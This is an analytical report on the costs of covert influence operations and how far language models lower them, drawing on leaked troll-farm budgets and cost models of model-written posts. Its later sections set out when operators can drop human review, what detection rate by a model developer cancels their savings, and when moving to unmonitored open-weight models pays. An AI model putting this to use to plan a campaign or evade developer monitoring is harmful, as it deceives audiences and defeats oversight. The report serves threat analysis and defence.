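# Which AI abilities lower the cost of influence operations

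## What an influence operation pays for and what counts as a persuaded person

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Governments and political parties run them, as do private firms that sell the service to clients. Under the definition in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), the message can be true or false, as long as the effort is covert or deceptive. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives a simple example in which one person sets up 100 fake profiles, each posing as an ordinary local, and spends a week using all of them to promote a single political opinion.

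The best-known operator is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" (an office of paid staff who post under false names) that started in Saint Petersburg in 2013 and tried to influence the 2016 US election. Language models, AI systems that write text on request, can now do part of such an office's work. How much money that saves depends on what else the operator has to pay for and what the money is meant to achieve. Doubts about whether such operations achieve their aims are older than AI. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether the campaigns move public opinion.

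### Where the money goes

Suppose a shipping company wants people in a neighbouring country to oppose a rival's lease on their main port. It pays a small agency $100,000 for a covert three-month campaign. Two planners spend the first weeks finding out what local people already dislike about the deal and where they discuss it online. Writers pose as dock workers and worried parents in posts, comments and a few longer articles. A technician opens 300 social media accounts, gives each a profile picture and a history, and keeps them active. Almost nobody follows a new account, so the agency buys advertisements and pays two local influencers to raise the subject. Some of the people who see all this come to oppose the lease. In the second month the platform finds and deletes a third of the accounts, and the agency replaces them.

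Real operations follow much the same path. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divide it into ten phases, from acquiring assets (email addresses, accounts, web domains, sometimes an office) to surviving a takedown. Writing is not among the ten, perhaps because the list covers only what investigators can observe. The operators in their cases spent very different amounts on reaching people. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, mostly posted its videos without even a hashtag to attract viewers, while the Internet Research Agency bought advertisements. Replacing blocked assets can also take a lot of work. When Meta blocked the web addresses of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites, the operators created hundreds of new ones.

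One equation brings these costs together:

**cost per persuaded person = (fixed + production + account + exposure + replacement costs) ÷ (people exposed × persuasion effect × share that lasts)**

The top line is total spending. For the port campaign it might look like this:

| Cost | What it buys | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Research, planning and set-up, whatever the number of posts | $10,000 |
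| Production | Writing, translation, images | $20,000 |
| Account | Opening accounts and keeping them active | $15,000 |
| Exposure | Advertisements and influencers | $45,000 |
| Replacement | New accounts and sites after takedowns | $10,000 |

The number of people whose position the campaign changed is the product of three terms. "People exposed" counts those who saw the material. The persuasion effect is the change in support among them, in percentage points, compared with a control group of similar people who saw none of it. The last term is the share of that change that lasts until it matters to the operator, such as until a vote. If the port campaign reaches 200,000 people, changes support among them by 2 points and keeps 40% of that change, it has persuaded 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 1,600 people, at $62.50 each.

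### Receiving and accepting

The bottom line rests on the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A person has to do the first before the second. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI persuasion for dealing almost entirely with acceptance. Experimenters pay people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, so their results leave out the cost of getting anyone's attention. The equation multiplies the number of people exposed, which depends on reception, by the persuasion effect, which depends on acceptance, so even a superb argument has no effect if nobody sees it.

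Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter with an ordinary video advertisement, counting exposure as the only cost. In their survey experiment, the persuasive video raised support for a policy by about 13 points at once and about 5 points five weeks later, so a little under 40% of the effect lasted. Participants had to watch the video, but real viewers can ignore advertisements, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would carry over to real life and used the lowest answer, 1%. One percent of the 5-point lasting effect is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 persuaded voters per view. At $50 per thousand views, each view costs $0.05, and $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

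The median expert, however, had estimated 14%, which would make the same advertisement cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Changing only the assumed acceptance rate changes the result fourteenfold, which is a reason to distrust any cost per persuaded person quoted to the dollar.

### Why likes and views do not count

Suppose opposition to the port lease stood at 50% before the campaign and rose to 54% among the people who saw it. A strike closed the port that month, and opposition rose to 52% among similar people who never saw the campaign. The campaign's effect is therefore 2 points, though the agency will be tempted to report 4. This is a net figure, so it would be the same if the posts won over five people in every hundred and irritated three others into backing the lease. The most reliable way to measure the effect is to decide at random who sees the message. Chen and colleagues showed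 their comparison group a video on an unrelated subject.

*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, makes the same argument about digital influence in general. It treats platform metrics as intermediate variables, useful only so far as they help to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In a study that Goldstein and colleagues cite, Christopher Bail and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not. They found no substantial effect on the users' political attitudes, even though an engagement count would have recorded every interaction as a success.

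Views are also easy to fake. Anthropic describes a platform, linked to a Turkish technology company, that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia. Its dashboard had a setting for the number of artificial views per target, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account.

Asking people how convincing a text sounds is also a poor way to measure persuasion. According to Chen and colleagues, such ratings rarely correlate with measured changes in attitude. A model could score well because it writes the way people expect persuasive writing to sound. Chen and colleagues fault OpenAI for basing much of its assessment of the o1 model's political persuasion on these ratings.

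### The ceiling on savings

If a model did all the writing for the port campaign for free, spending would drop from $100,000 to $80,000 and the cost per persuaded person from $62.50 to $50. Production is 20% of the campaign's spending, so making it cheaper can't lower the total by more than 20%. In general, the percentage saved on the whole operation equals production's share of spending times the percentage by which production gets cheaper. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%, which would save the port campaign up to 14% of its total spending. Musser warns that content may cost some operators less than accounts or distribution do. An operation that spends 60% of its budget on writing, however, could save up to 60%. Estimating the savings for real operations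 therefore requires data on what operators have spent.

The ceiling applies only to the top line of the equation. If the model's text were twice as persuasive as the writers', the cost per persuaded person would halve even with no saving on wages. The agency could also add the $20,000 to the $45,000 it already spends on exposure and persuade about 44% more people for the same total budget, if the price of exposure stayed the same. The calculation is also based on the old way of working. No agency would pay staff to hold a private conversation with each of 200,000 people, so a budget for human writers is no basis for estimating the value of a model that does.

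### Break-even, saturation and no review

Production savings arrive unevenly as models improve. Suppose a writer costs the agency 40 cents a post, while prompting a model and checking one output takes a quarter of the time and so costs 10 cents, ignoring the small cost of computing. If one output in ten is usable, each usable post costs a dollar, and the writers are still cheaper. If one in four is usable, the two methods cost the same. This is the break-even threshold, the level of an ability above which the model is cheaper than the operator's next best method. Musser puts the condition for savings roughly as α > 1/p. Here p is the usable share, the fraction of outputs that an operator can post with at most light editing, and α is the review speed-up, how many times faster a person can generate and check an output than write a post.

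Past break-even the cost falls quickly and then hardly at all:

| Usable share | Cost of a usable post |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 |
| 25% (break-even) | 40 cents |
| 50% | 20 cents |
| 80% | 12.5 cents |
| 100% | 10 cents |

Improvement beyond 80% can save at most 2.5 cents, because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. This is saturation, the point after which further gains in an ability save almost nothing.

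Removing the reviewer takes a different kind of improvement, in reliability. The no-review threshold is the reliability at which an operator can stop paying a person to check posts, and it depends on how much damage a bad post does. If an unchecked bad post costs the agency $20 on average, in lost accounts and an angry client, checking at 10 cents a post is worth the money until fewer than one post in 200 is bad. A model that is right 99% of the time would still need a reviewer. An operation that only wants to fill a discussion with noise has much less to lose, and Musser thought in 2023 that full automation might already suit it.

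The writers account for one fifth of the port budget. Replacing them with a perfect model and a reviewer saves 15% of total spending, and dismissing the reviewer saves the other 5%.

### Measuring reach and uplift

Investigators seldom have a control group, but they can see where the content travelled, and many of them grade its spread on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Category One operations stay in one community on one platform. Category Two operations reach several platforms or several communities, and Category Three operations reach several of both. In Category Four, mainstream media pick up the material, and in Category Five, celebrities or political candidates do. Category Six operations trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence.

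Most recent AI cases sit near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout by a Chinese campaign against American data centres. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* notes. Anthropic gave Category Two to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, and Category Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The Russian operation was graded higher because it had a radio station to broadcast its material every day, but nobody knows how many listeners changed their minds.

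Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in behaviour. It helps estimate how many people were exposed to an operation, but not its other results. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that some operations work by building relationships or joining communities, and can succeed without spreading widely.

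Uplift is a separate measure of how much more an operator achieves with AI than the same operator would without it. Anthropic looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Uplift depends heavily on what one counts. Free AI writing might let the port agency publish ten times as many posts, but its uplift in persuaded people per dollar would be 25% if it kept the savings, or about 44% if it spent them on advertising. For a lone activist who could never have hired writers, the same model could make a campaign possible.

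### Operations that want something else

Many operators are not trying to persuade anyone. Goldstein and colleagues list two other aims: activating people who already agree and distracting people from an awkward subject. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Neither would have happened otherwise, so the operation had a clear effect even if it changed no one's opinion.

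Changing what people talk about can be an aim in itself. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University and their colleagues measured this. They followed 11 fabricated stories about luxury purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had planted. The stories often contained a word, such as Cartier, that people had not previously used about him, so the researchers could count the posts on X that paired it with his name. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy. This measure doesn't depend on how many people believed the story.

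*Paths to Influence*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Linvill and Warren, 2023), defines the prominence of an idea as its own strength divided by the combined strength of all the ideas on the topic, including itself. An operator can therefore gain by boosting one idea or by weakening the others. Before the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, activists created the hashtag #GenocideGames to discuss the Uyghur minority, and accounts affiliated with China posted tens of thousands of messages under it, apparently to bury that discussion. Harassment has an even narrower target, and in one case the relevant audience was a single man. When Daryl Morey, the general manager of a US basketball team, tweeted support for Hong Kong's protesters in 2019, thousands of accounts attacked him, and he apologised.

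Sometimes an operator's audience is the people funding the operation. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain. This is easy to do because persuasion is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, lists internal reporting among the activities of both a Russian and an Iranian operation.

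Other operators write for machines. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American research institute, which published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Such an operator needs few fake accounts and little advertising. Production probably takes up most of its budget, so a model could save it a large share of its spending.

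## What operators have paid for staff, content and reach

Operators don't publish financial accounts, so outsiders piece together their spending from leaks, court filings and job advertisements. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Russia. Most of it dates from 2014 to 2024 and describes offices where people still did most of the writing, so it provides a baseline for comparing the cost of using AI models.

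### Wages and quotas at two troll farms

In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs for "social media specialists" and "content managers" at 40,000 rubles a month. Musser converts this to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and staff may have worked from 160 to 240 hours a month. A second estimate uses a press report that put the agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, half of it to be paid in cash. If all the cash went on wages for the 600 staff, they earned $3.62 to $5.44 an hour on average.

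Cyber Front Z, a later operation with apparent links to the Internet Research Agency, paid less. In 2022 a reporter from the Saint Petersburg outlet Fontanka applied for a job there and received an offer of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. The quota was 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour over eight to ten hours. Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to post only 50 times a day, or 5 to 6.25 times an hour over a day of the same length.

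From these figures Musser derives an average cost of $0.44 per post, within a possible range of $0.06 to $1.91. Musser drew wages and output separately and at random from the full ranges, so some draws combine the older Internet Research Agency's pay with Cyber Front Z's pace, a combination neither operator used. Matching each operator's wages to its own quota gives very different costs. Cyber Front Z paid $14 to $22 for a shift of 200 comments, or $0.07 to $0.11 per comment, while the Internet Research Agency, at its advertised pay, spent $0.57 to $1.52 per tweet.

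Part of that difference probably reflects the work of running an account, which someone who only writes quick comments doesn't have to do. A model that only writes text would save less than the full price of the tweet. In a companion article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Musser acknowledges that the plausible ranges can be too wide to support much confidence in any single set of values.

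### Project Lakhta's books

The Internet Research Agency was part of a larger programme, Project Lakhta, which the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded through his company Concord. In 2018 the United States charged the programme's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova. *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), by an FBI agent, summarises her books and converts the sums at 60 rubles to the dollar. The programme spent 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and 733 million ($12.2 million) in 2017. By June 2018 the monthly budget had reached 114 million rubles ($1.9 million). The money covered every Lakhta entity, including news sites and operations aimed at Russians, Ukrainians and the European Union, as well as office rent and garbage disposal.

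Holt gives a few individual sums for the first half of 2018: 3.7 million rubles for Facebook advertisements, 385,000 for Instagram advertisements, and 1.1 million for bloggers and developing Twitter accounts. Together they make up 0.8% of the proposed budget for that period, which was more than 650 million rubles.

Lakhta's budgets also had lines for advertising on the Russian network VKontakte, promoting news posts and buying posts on social networks, but Holt gives no amounts for these. He was writing to establish probable cause in an American court and included only the facts he needed for that. The true share for advertising could be several times higher than the small one his figures suggest.

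### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow public relations firm that ran much of the Doppelganger operation under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. Journalists obtained more than 3,000 of its files in 2024. The public record includes some of its costs but not its total budget.

The clearest spending figures are for advertising on Meta's platforms. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimates that the firm spent about $455,000 on it from June 2022 to July 2024. The paper takes the average price of reaching a thousand accounts from 480 screenshots that the firm's staff made of their advertising dashboard in 2022, multiplies it by the recorded reach of thousands of later advertisements, and adds older estimates for the months before August 2023. The firm probably spent more, because the estimate assumes that the 2022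 price still held in 2024 and leaves out target countries such as the United States and Israel. The advertisements in the screenshots cost about $48,000 and brought in 74,000 clicks, so getting one person to open a fake article cost about 65 cents, more than Musser's average for writing a post.

The figures for writers' pay come from one man, quoted in Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, whose monthly writing instructions matched the leaked files. Translators earned 80,000 rubles a month and writers 100,000 to 120,000, in cash, for part-time remote work. At 90 rubles to the dollar, roughly the 2024 rate, that is about $890 for a translator and $1,100 to $1,330 for a writer. The firm's estimated advertising spending averaged $29,500 a month between October 2023 and July 2024, enough to pay about 24 writers at these rates.

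According to an FBI affidavit released by the US Department of Justice (2024), the firm held at least 27 invoices for translation, worth thousands of dollars. One of its manuals divides a campaign into monitoring, analytics, content production and content delivery, and calls for ten comments and three teasers for each article. Another document sets a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany combined. At Cyber Front Z's pace, that would take about 15 people. Even at Explainer's higher wages, they would have cost about $18,000 a month, well below the advertising bill.

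### The Company

After Prigozhin died in 2023, Russia's foreign intelligence service took over his network of political consultants in Africa, which its staff call the Company. An anonymous source leaked 1,431 pages of the Company's documents. Peruchon and Layan (2026), in *Propaganda Machine*, put the Company's budget for January to October 2024 at $7.3 million. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), which draws on the same leak, gives almost 660 million rubles, or $8.6 million. The two reports probably used different exchange rates, since 660 million rubles is $7.3 million at 90 to the dollar and $8.6 million at 77.

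The Company's biggest known expense was paying newspapers and websites to publish its articles, which often took more than $300,000 a month out of a budget of about $750,000. All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) cites an internal statement for August 2024 that lists 516 articles for $340,000, or $659 each. Euromaidan Press' *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a promising country for influence operations* (2026) found a similar price, about $631 per article, in one campaign that cost $39,800. Prices varied a lot by country. Peruchon and Layan found payments of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya.

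Most of this money paid for placement in outlets that already had readers. The writing cost much less. According to Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, Prigozhin's people offered the journalist Ephrem Yalike 30,000 CFA francs (€45) an article in 2019. At $50 each, writing all 516 articles would have cost about $26,000, or 3% of the monthly budget.

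Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) says the whole $7.3 million went to influencers and journalists. That can't be right if monthly spending on articles was around $300,000. The 700 stories the article counts, at no more than $700 each, also add up to less than half a million dollars. The Company had other expenses too. It had 98 operatives by May 2024, commissioned opinion polls of more than a thousand people in Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and helped fund a radio station. In February 2024 it spent about $57,000 on a pro-Trump motorcycle rally in the Central African Republic and several similar events. Video was a minor expense for Prigozhin's network, at least in 2022. Receipts from that year that Africa Confidential examined showed $300 or $500 per video and about $3,000 for a batch of ten.

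### How far to trust the figures

Khusyaynova's records of past spending are probably the best evidence here, because she was accounting to her own funder for bills already paid. The Social Design Agency wrote many of its documents to impress a client. In one report described by VSquare, it took credit for 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Its staff list had eight "commentators" and one bot farm operator. Each commentator would have had to write about 35,000 comments a day, while Cyber Front Z asked its workers for 200. Either software posted nearly all of the comments or someone inflated the number. At Musser's 44 cents a post, they would have cost $15 million, so an operator's wage bill can't be estimated from its claimed output.

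The firm's evidence of success was no better. Bouchaud and colleagues describe an internal study in which staff counted how many fact-checks in four European countries dealt with the firm's own material. The staff treated a high count as proof of impact in France and Germany and recommended expanding into Italy and Spain. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) concluded from the leaked files that others had overestimated Doppelganger's impact and that the firm had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its position.

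The Company's staff also exaggerated their results. They estimated that a forged letter about British interference in Namibia had reached 1.7 million people, and Peruchon and Layan found them taking credit for other organisations' achievements. In Lakhta's case, the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System* notes that the complaint does not allege any effect on an election's outcome. Rough spending figures exist for a few operators, but nobody has a credible count of the people they persuaded, so the cost per person persuaded can't be calculated.

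Some of the money may never have reached an operation. Veridica's *The Shadow Factory of Influence*, an opinion piece about leaked files on Russian influence spending in Moldova, puts the annual budget at 5 to 8 billion rubles, or more than $50–80 million. Up to 30–40% of it is listed under headings such as "special projects" and "consulting services", which the piece suggests may hide embezzlement. Money also reportedly passes through firms in Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkey, with 10–15% skimmed off at every step. Three such cuts would leave 61–73% of the original sum. If that is accurate, middlemen may cost Moscow more than writers do. A contractor that replaced its writers with a model would also have an incentive to keep billing for the writers.

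Finally, the evidence comes only from operators who were caught or betrayed. An organisation with a chief accountant and a translation desk produces thousands of pages that can leak, while a person working alone at home produces almost none. The evidence therefore probably overstates the share of spending that goes to management and understates the share that goes to writing.

### What cheap text could save

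The table shows how each budget was divided, as far as the sources allow. "Inferred" marks a share that depends on an assumption about what a payment was for or what a piece of work cost. The Social Design Agency is missing because its total budget is unknown.

| Operator and period | Total | Writing | Accounts | Advertising and paid placement | Management and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
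| Internet Research Agency, 2014 | $10 million | Under 50% (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Project Lakhta, January–June 2018 | Over $10 million | Unknown | About 0.2%, including bloggers | At least 0.6% | Up to 99%, including writing |
| The Company, January–October 2024 | $7.3 million | About 3%, articles only (inferred) | Unknown | About 40% (inferred) | Over half (inferred) |
| Moldova programme, one year | Over $50–80 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 30–40% in vague budget lines |

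Text that cost nothing to produce would save a state-backed troll farm like the Internet Research Agency at most half its budget, and only if all the cash went on pay and every employee was a writer. But Holt describes Lakhta as having departments for graphics, analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. If writers received 60% of the wages, free text would save 30% of the total budget. In Musser's best case, where the cost of content falls by 70%, the saving would be 21%.

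When wages are low, operators also save very little by replacing a human-written post with a generated one. Cyber Front Z would have saved at most 11 cents a comment with a perfect, free model. An agency that paid its writers $20 an hour, and whose writers posted at the Internet Research Agency's Twitter rate, would save up to $4 a post.

If the Company got its articles for free, the $26,000 a month it saved would pay for only about 40 more placements, an increase of 8%. An operator that published on its own invented news sites would avoid the placement fees but would have to find its own readers.

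A commercial firm has more to gain from spending less on writers, but its client may not benefit. *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of a leaked Social Design Agency plan, lists monthly targets that include 400 new long articles for two of the firm's projects, not counting translations. If a writer finished one every working day, the firm would need 20 writers, costing about $24,000 a month using Explainer's wage figures. That is close to its earlier spending on Meta advertisements, so text could be a large part of the firm's spending. If the client has agreed a fixed price, however, whatever the firm saves on writers becomes profit. The client's cost per persuaded person falls only if the firm lowers its price or does more for the same money.

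None of the leaks covers a lone operator, who mainly spends time rather than money. For example, an activist might spend 20 hours a week on a covert campaign, 15 of them writing, and buy no advertising. If AI did the writing, the activist would save up to 75% of that time, a larger share than any organisation in the table could save. This might save no money, and the activist would still have to find a way to get the posts seen.

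## When a model is cheaper than a paid writer of short posts

To save money, a language model must produce a comment or tweet for less than troll farms pay a person to write one. Musser's 2023 analysis compares these costs for posts of about 40 tokens, the pieces of words by which AI developers measure and charge for text. It covers only the cost of producing the posts, so accounts and advertising cost the same with or without the model.

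### From an hourly wage to the cost of a post

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. With a model, the writer becomes a reviewer who handles outputs α times as fast, so the labour on each one costs w/(αL). Running the model once adds a computing cost, IC. Only a share p of the outputs is usable, so the operator has to pay for 1/p outputs to get one post:

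**cost of a usable post from a model = (w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p**

Suppose a writer earns $3 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, or 30 cents a post. This price is realistic. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, cites a NewsGuard report that Russian troll-farm workers earned $660 a month for 100 comments a day, which is also 30 cents a comment over 22 working days. At the same wage, a reviewer who checks model outputs five times as fast as the writer writes posts would check 50 an hour, at 6 cents each. If running the model costs another cent per output and half the outputs are usable, each usable post costs 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 cents.

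The two methods cost the same when

**p = 1/α + IC × L/w**

In the example, the break-even p is 0.20 + 0.03, so the model breaks even when 23% of its outputs are usable. The operator saves a share of the writing cost equal to 1 − (break-even p / actual p), which is 53% when half the outputs are usable, 69% when three quarters are and 77% when all are.

### Why one usable post in four was enough

Nobody outside these operations knows the true values, so Musser drew them at random 10,000 times. Wages and posting rates came from the two Russian troll farms, α ranged from 2 to 10, and running the model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable, and in 95% of the draws the break-even share was between 12% and 51%. The reviewer's time accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points, and computing accounts for the rest.

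Nearly all the uncertainty comes from α, and the evidence for it is from programmers. In one study they accepted 25% of an AI assistant's suggestions and worked 6% faster, which implies that handling a suggestion took a little under a quarter of the time needed to write the code, an α of just over 4. Other studies gave values from about 2 to 10. Applying these values to propaganda is a guess. A Cyber Front Z worker had to write a comment every two and a half to three minutes, so a reviewer with an α of 5 would have about half a minute to prompt the model, read the output and decide whether to use it. That seems feasible for a comment, though an operator who wanted each post to fit a particular conversation would need longer. α and p also depend on each other, because taking more care over prompts and edits raises p and lowers α.

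Even the pessimistic end of the range was within reach of early models. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles, and only two missed the point the researchers had assigned. Relevance is a low bar for "usable", but 16 of the 18 articles (89%) met it, and a model has more room to go wrong in an article than in a tweet. Models had probably been above the 25% threshold for some years by the time Musser published it.

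With a usable share of 75%, Musser's operator saves a little over 67% of the cost of each post, or about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. If we pair each troll farm's pay with its own pace, and assume an α of 5 and negligible computing costs, Cyber Front Z would save 5 to 8 cents a comment, or $500,000 to $800,000 over the campaign. The Internet Research Agency would save 42 cents to $1.11 a tweet, or $4.2 to $11.1 million, but only if the model also did the Twitter staff's other work.

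Few operators post that much. Using the data on state-linked accounts that Twitter released for October 2018 to December 2021, Musser estimated that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey posted more than 10 million tweets. Russia posted about 5 million. At 30 cents saved per tweet, Russia would have saved $1.5 million in a little over three years, or roughly half a million dollars a year. By comparison, Project Lakhta spent $12.2 million in 2017. Twitter's releases had long gaps, so the real volumes were higher, but they would have to be many times higher for the savings to make much difference to a budget that size.

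### What current prices change

In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for text from GPT-4, its best model at the time. The best model on its current price list, GPT-6 Astra, costs almost as much, at $50. The big change is at the cheap end, where GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also become cheap to rent from their developers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 outside peak hours (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026), and the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

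| Writer | Cost of 1,000 posts of 40 tokens |
|---|---|
| Person at 30 cents a post | $300 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | $2.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | $0.024 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | $0.02 |

Instructions cost extra. Sending Luna a 500-token prompt with every post would add 5 cents per thousand posts. A model that reasons at length before answering also runs up a larger bill. Still, a hundredth of a cent per post is a reasonable figure for a cheap model in late 2026, a hundred times less than the cent in the worked example. The new price makes surprisingly little difference as long as a person checks the posts:

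| Method | At 1 cent per output | At 0.01 cents per output |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Model and reviewer, half usable | 14 cents | 12 cents |
| Model and reviewer, all usable | 7 cents | 6 cents |
| Model alone, all usable | 1 cent | 0.01 cents |

The share of output that must be usable to break even falls only from 23% to 20%. Operators with the worst-paid staff gain most from cheaper computing. Cyber Front Z paid about 9 cents per comment, so if a model cost 2.4 cents to run, the top of Musser's range, about 47% of its output would have had to be usable to break even. Now that operator's threshold is also about 20%.

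### Doing without the reviewer

Once every output is usable, the reviewer's pay makes up nearly all of the remaining cost of 6 cents per post, so the only large saving left in production is to stop checking. That would save about $600,000 over 10 million posts. It would also remove a limit on volume, because about 100 reviewers, each checking 50 outputs an hour, would need a year to check that many posts.

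The model passes the no-review threshold when

**(1 − p) × damage per bad post < w/(αL)**

Here p is the share of posts fit to publish unread and unedited, so it is lower than the share a reviewer could use. At the port agency's $20 per bad post, the operator can do without a reviewer if the model makes at most one mistake in 333 posts. If a bad post from an account nobody follows does 10 cents of damage, the operator can do without one even when more than half the posts are bad. An operator has less reason to replace reviewers who are paid less. At Cyber Front Z's wages, a check would cost about 2 cents, so with $20 at stake the model could make at most one mistake in about 1,000 posts.

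By 2023, some operators had stopped checking what their models wrote. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that gave themselves away that year by posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which no reviewer would have approved. More recently, someone in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and describes the operation as running with minimal human oversight. It promoted a party that was out of power and apparently not involved, so mistakes would not have embarrassed a client.

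Software can do some of the checking too. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had small models write political messages in assigned personas on ordinary hardware, and graded the messages automatically. Running a model a second time costs about as little as the first, so if automatic checks catch most bad posts, the no-review threshold becomes much easier to reach. But a check that a message fits its persona may not catch the one that will lose the operator its client. Olejnik also found that extreme content became more common when the models had to answer counter-arguments. This suggests operators can stop reviewing stand-alone posts well before they can stop reviewing replies.

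### When the developer is watching

So far the operator has been free to use the model undisturbed. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can look for misuse and ban accounts. Musser adds this risk to the formula with two more quantities. The detection rate, λ, is the chance that any one output leads the developer to discover the operator, and the penalty, P, is what each discovery costs:

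**cost of a usable post from a monitored model = (w/(αL) + IC + λP) ÷ p**

Unusable outputs can give the operator away as well, so dividing by p raises the cost of detection along with everything else. Musser assumes that a banned operator simply opens a new account, which takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, and that the developer then has to start again from nothing. Taking the middle of that range, an hour and a quarter, P is $3.75 at $3 an hour. With three quarters of the outputs usable and current computing prices, the costs are as follows:

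| Chance of detection per output | Cost of detection per usable post | Total cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 cents | 8 cents |
| 0.1% | 0.5 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 1% | 5 cents | 13 cents |
| 4.4% | 22 cents | 30 cents |
| 10% | 50 cents | 58 cents |

At a detection rate of 4.4%, the model no longer saves the operator money over human writers. Above that rate, better monitoring adds no further cost because the operator has stopped using the model. Musser's simulation gives similar results. Monitoring costs operators almost nothing at detection rates below about 0.1%, adds a noticeable cost between 0.1% and 1%, and cancels the savings somewhere between 1% and 10%. If 75% of the model's outputs are usable, the savings disappear at an average detection rate of 4%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%. In the companion article for CSET, Musser concedes that detecting one output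 in ten would be extremely hard in practice.

The penalty is the weakest assumption here. When Anthropic, for example, discovers an operation today, it closes the account, passes what it has learned to social media platforms and other AI developers, and builds detection tools around the operator's habits, which may speed up the next discovery. If being caught costs an operator $1,000 in lost social media accounts and websites, a detection rate of one in 6,000 outputs is enough to make human writers cheaper. Monitoring could therefore deter much more than Musser's figures imply, provided that the operator has no other model to use.

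### Open-weight models as a fallback

An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own or rented machines avoids the developer's monitoring altogether. The price of this privacy is whatever the open model lacks in quality. If p₁ is the usable share of the closed model and p₂ that of the open one, and both cost the same to run, the operator should switch when

**λP > (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂**

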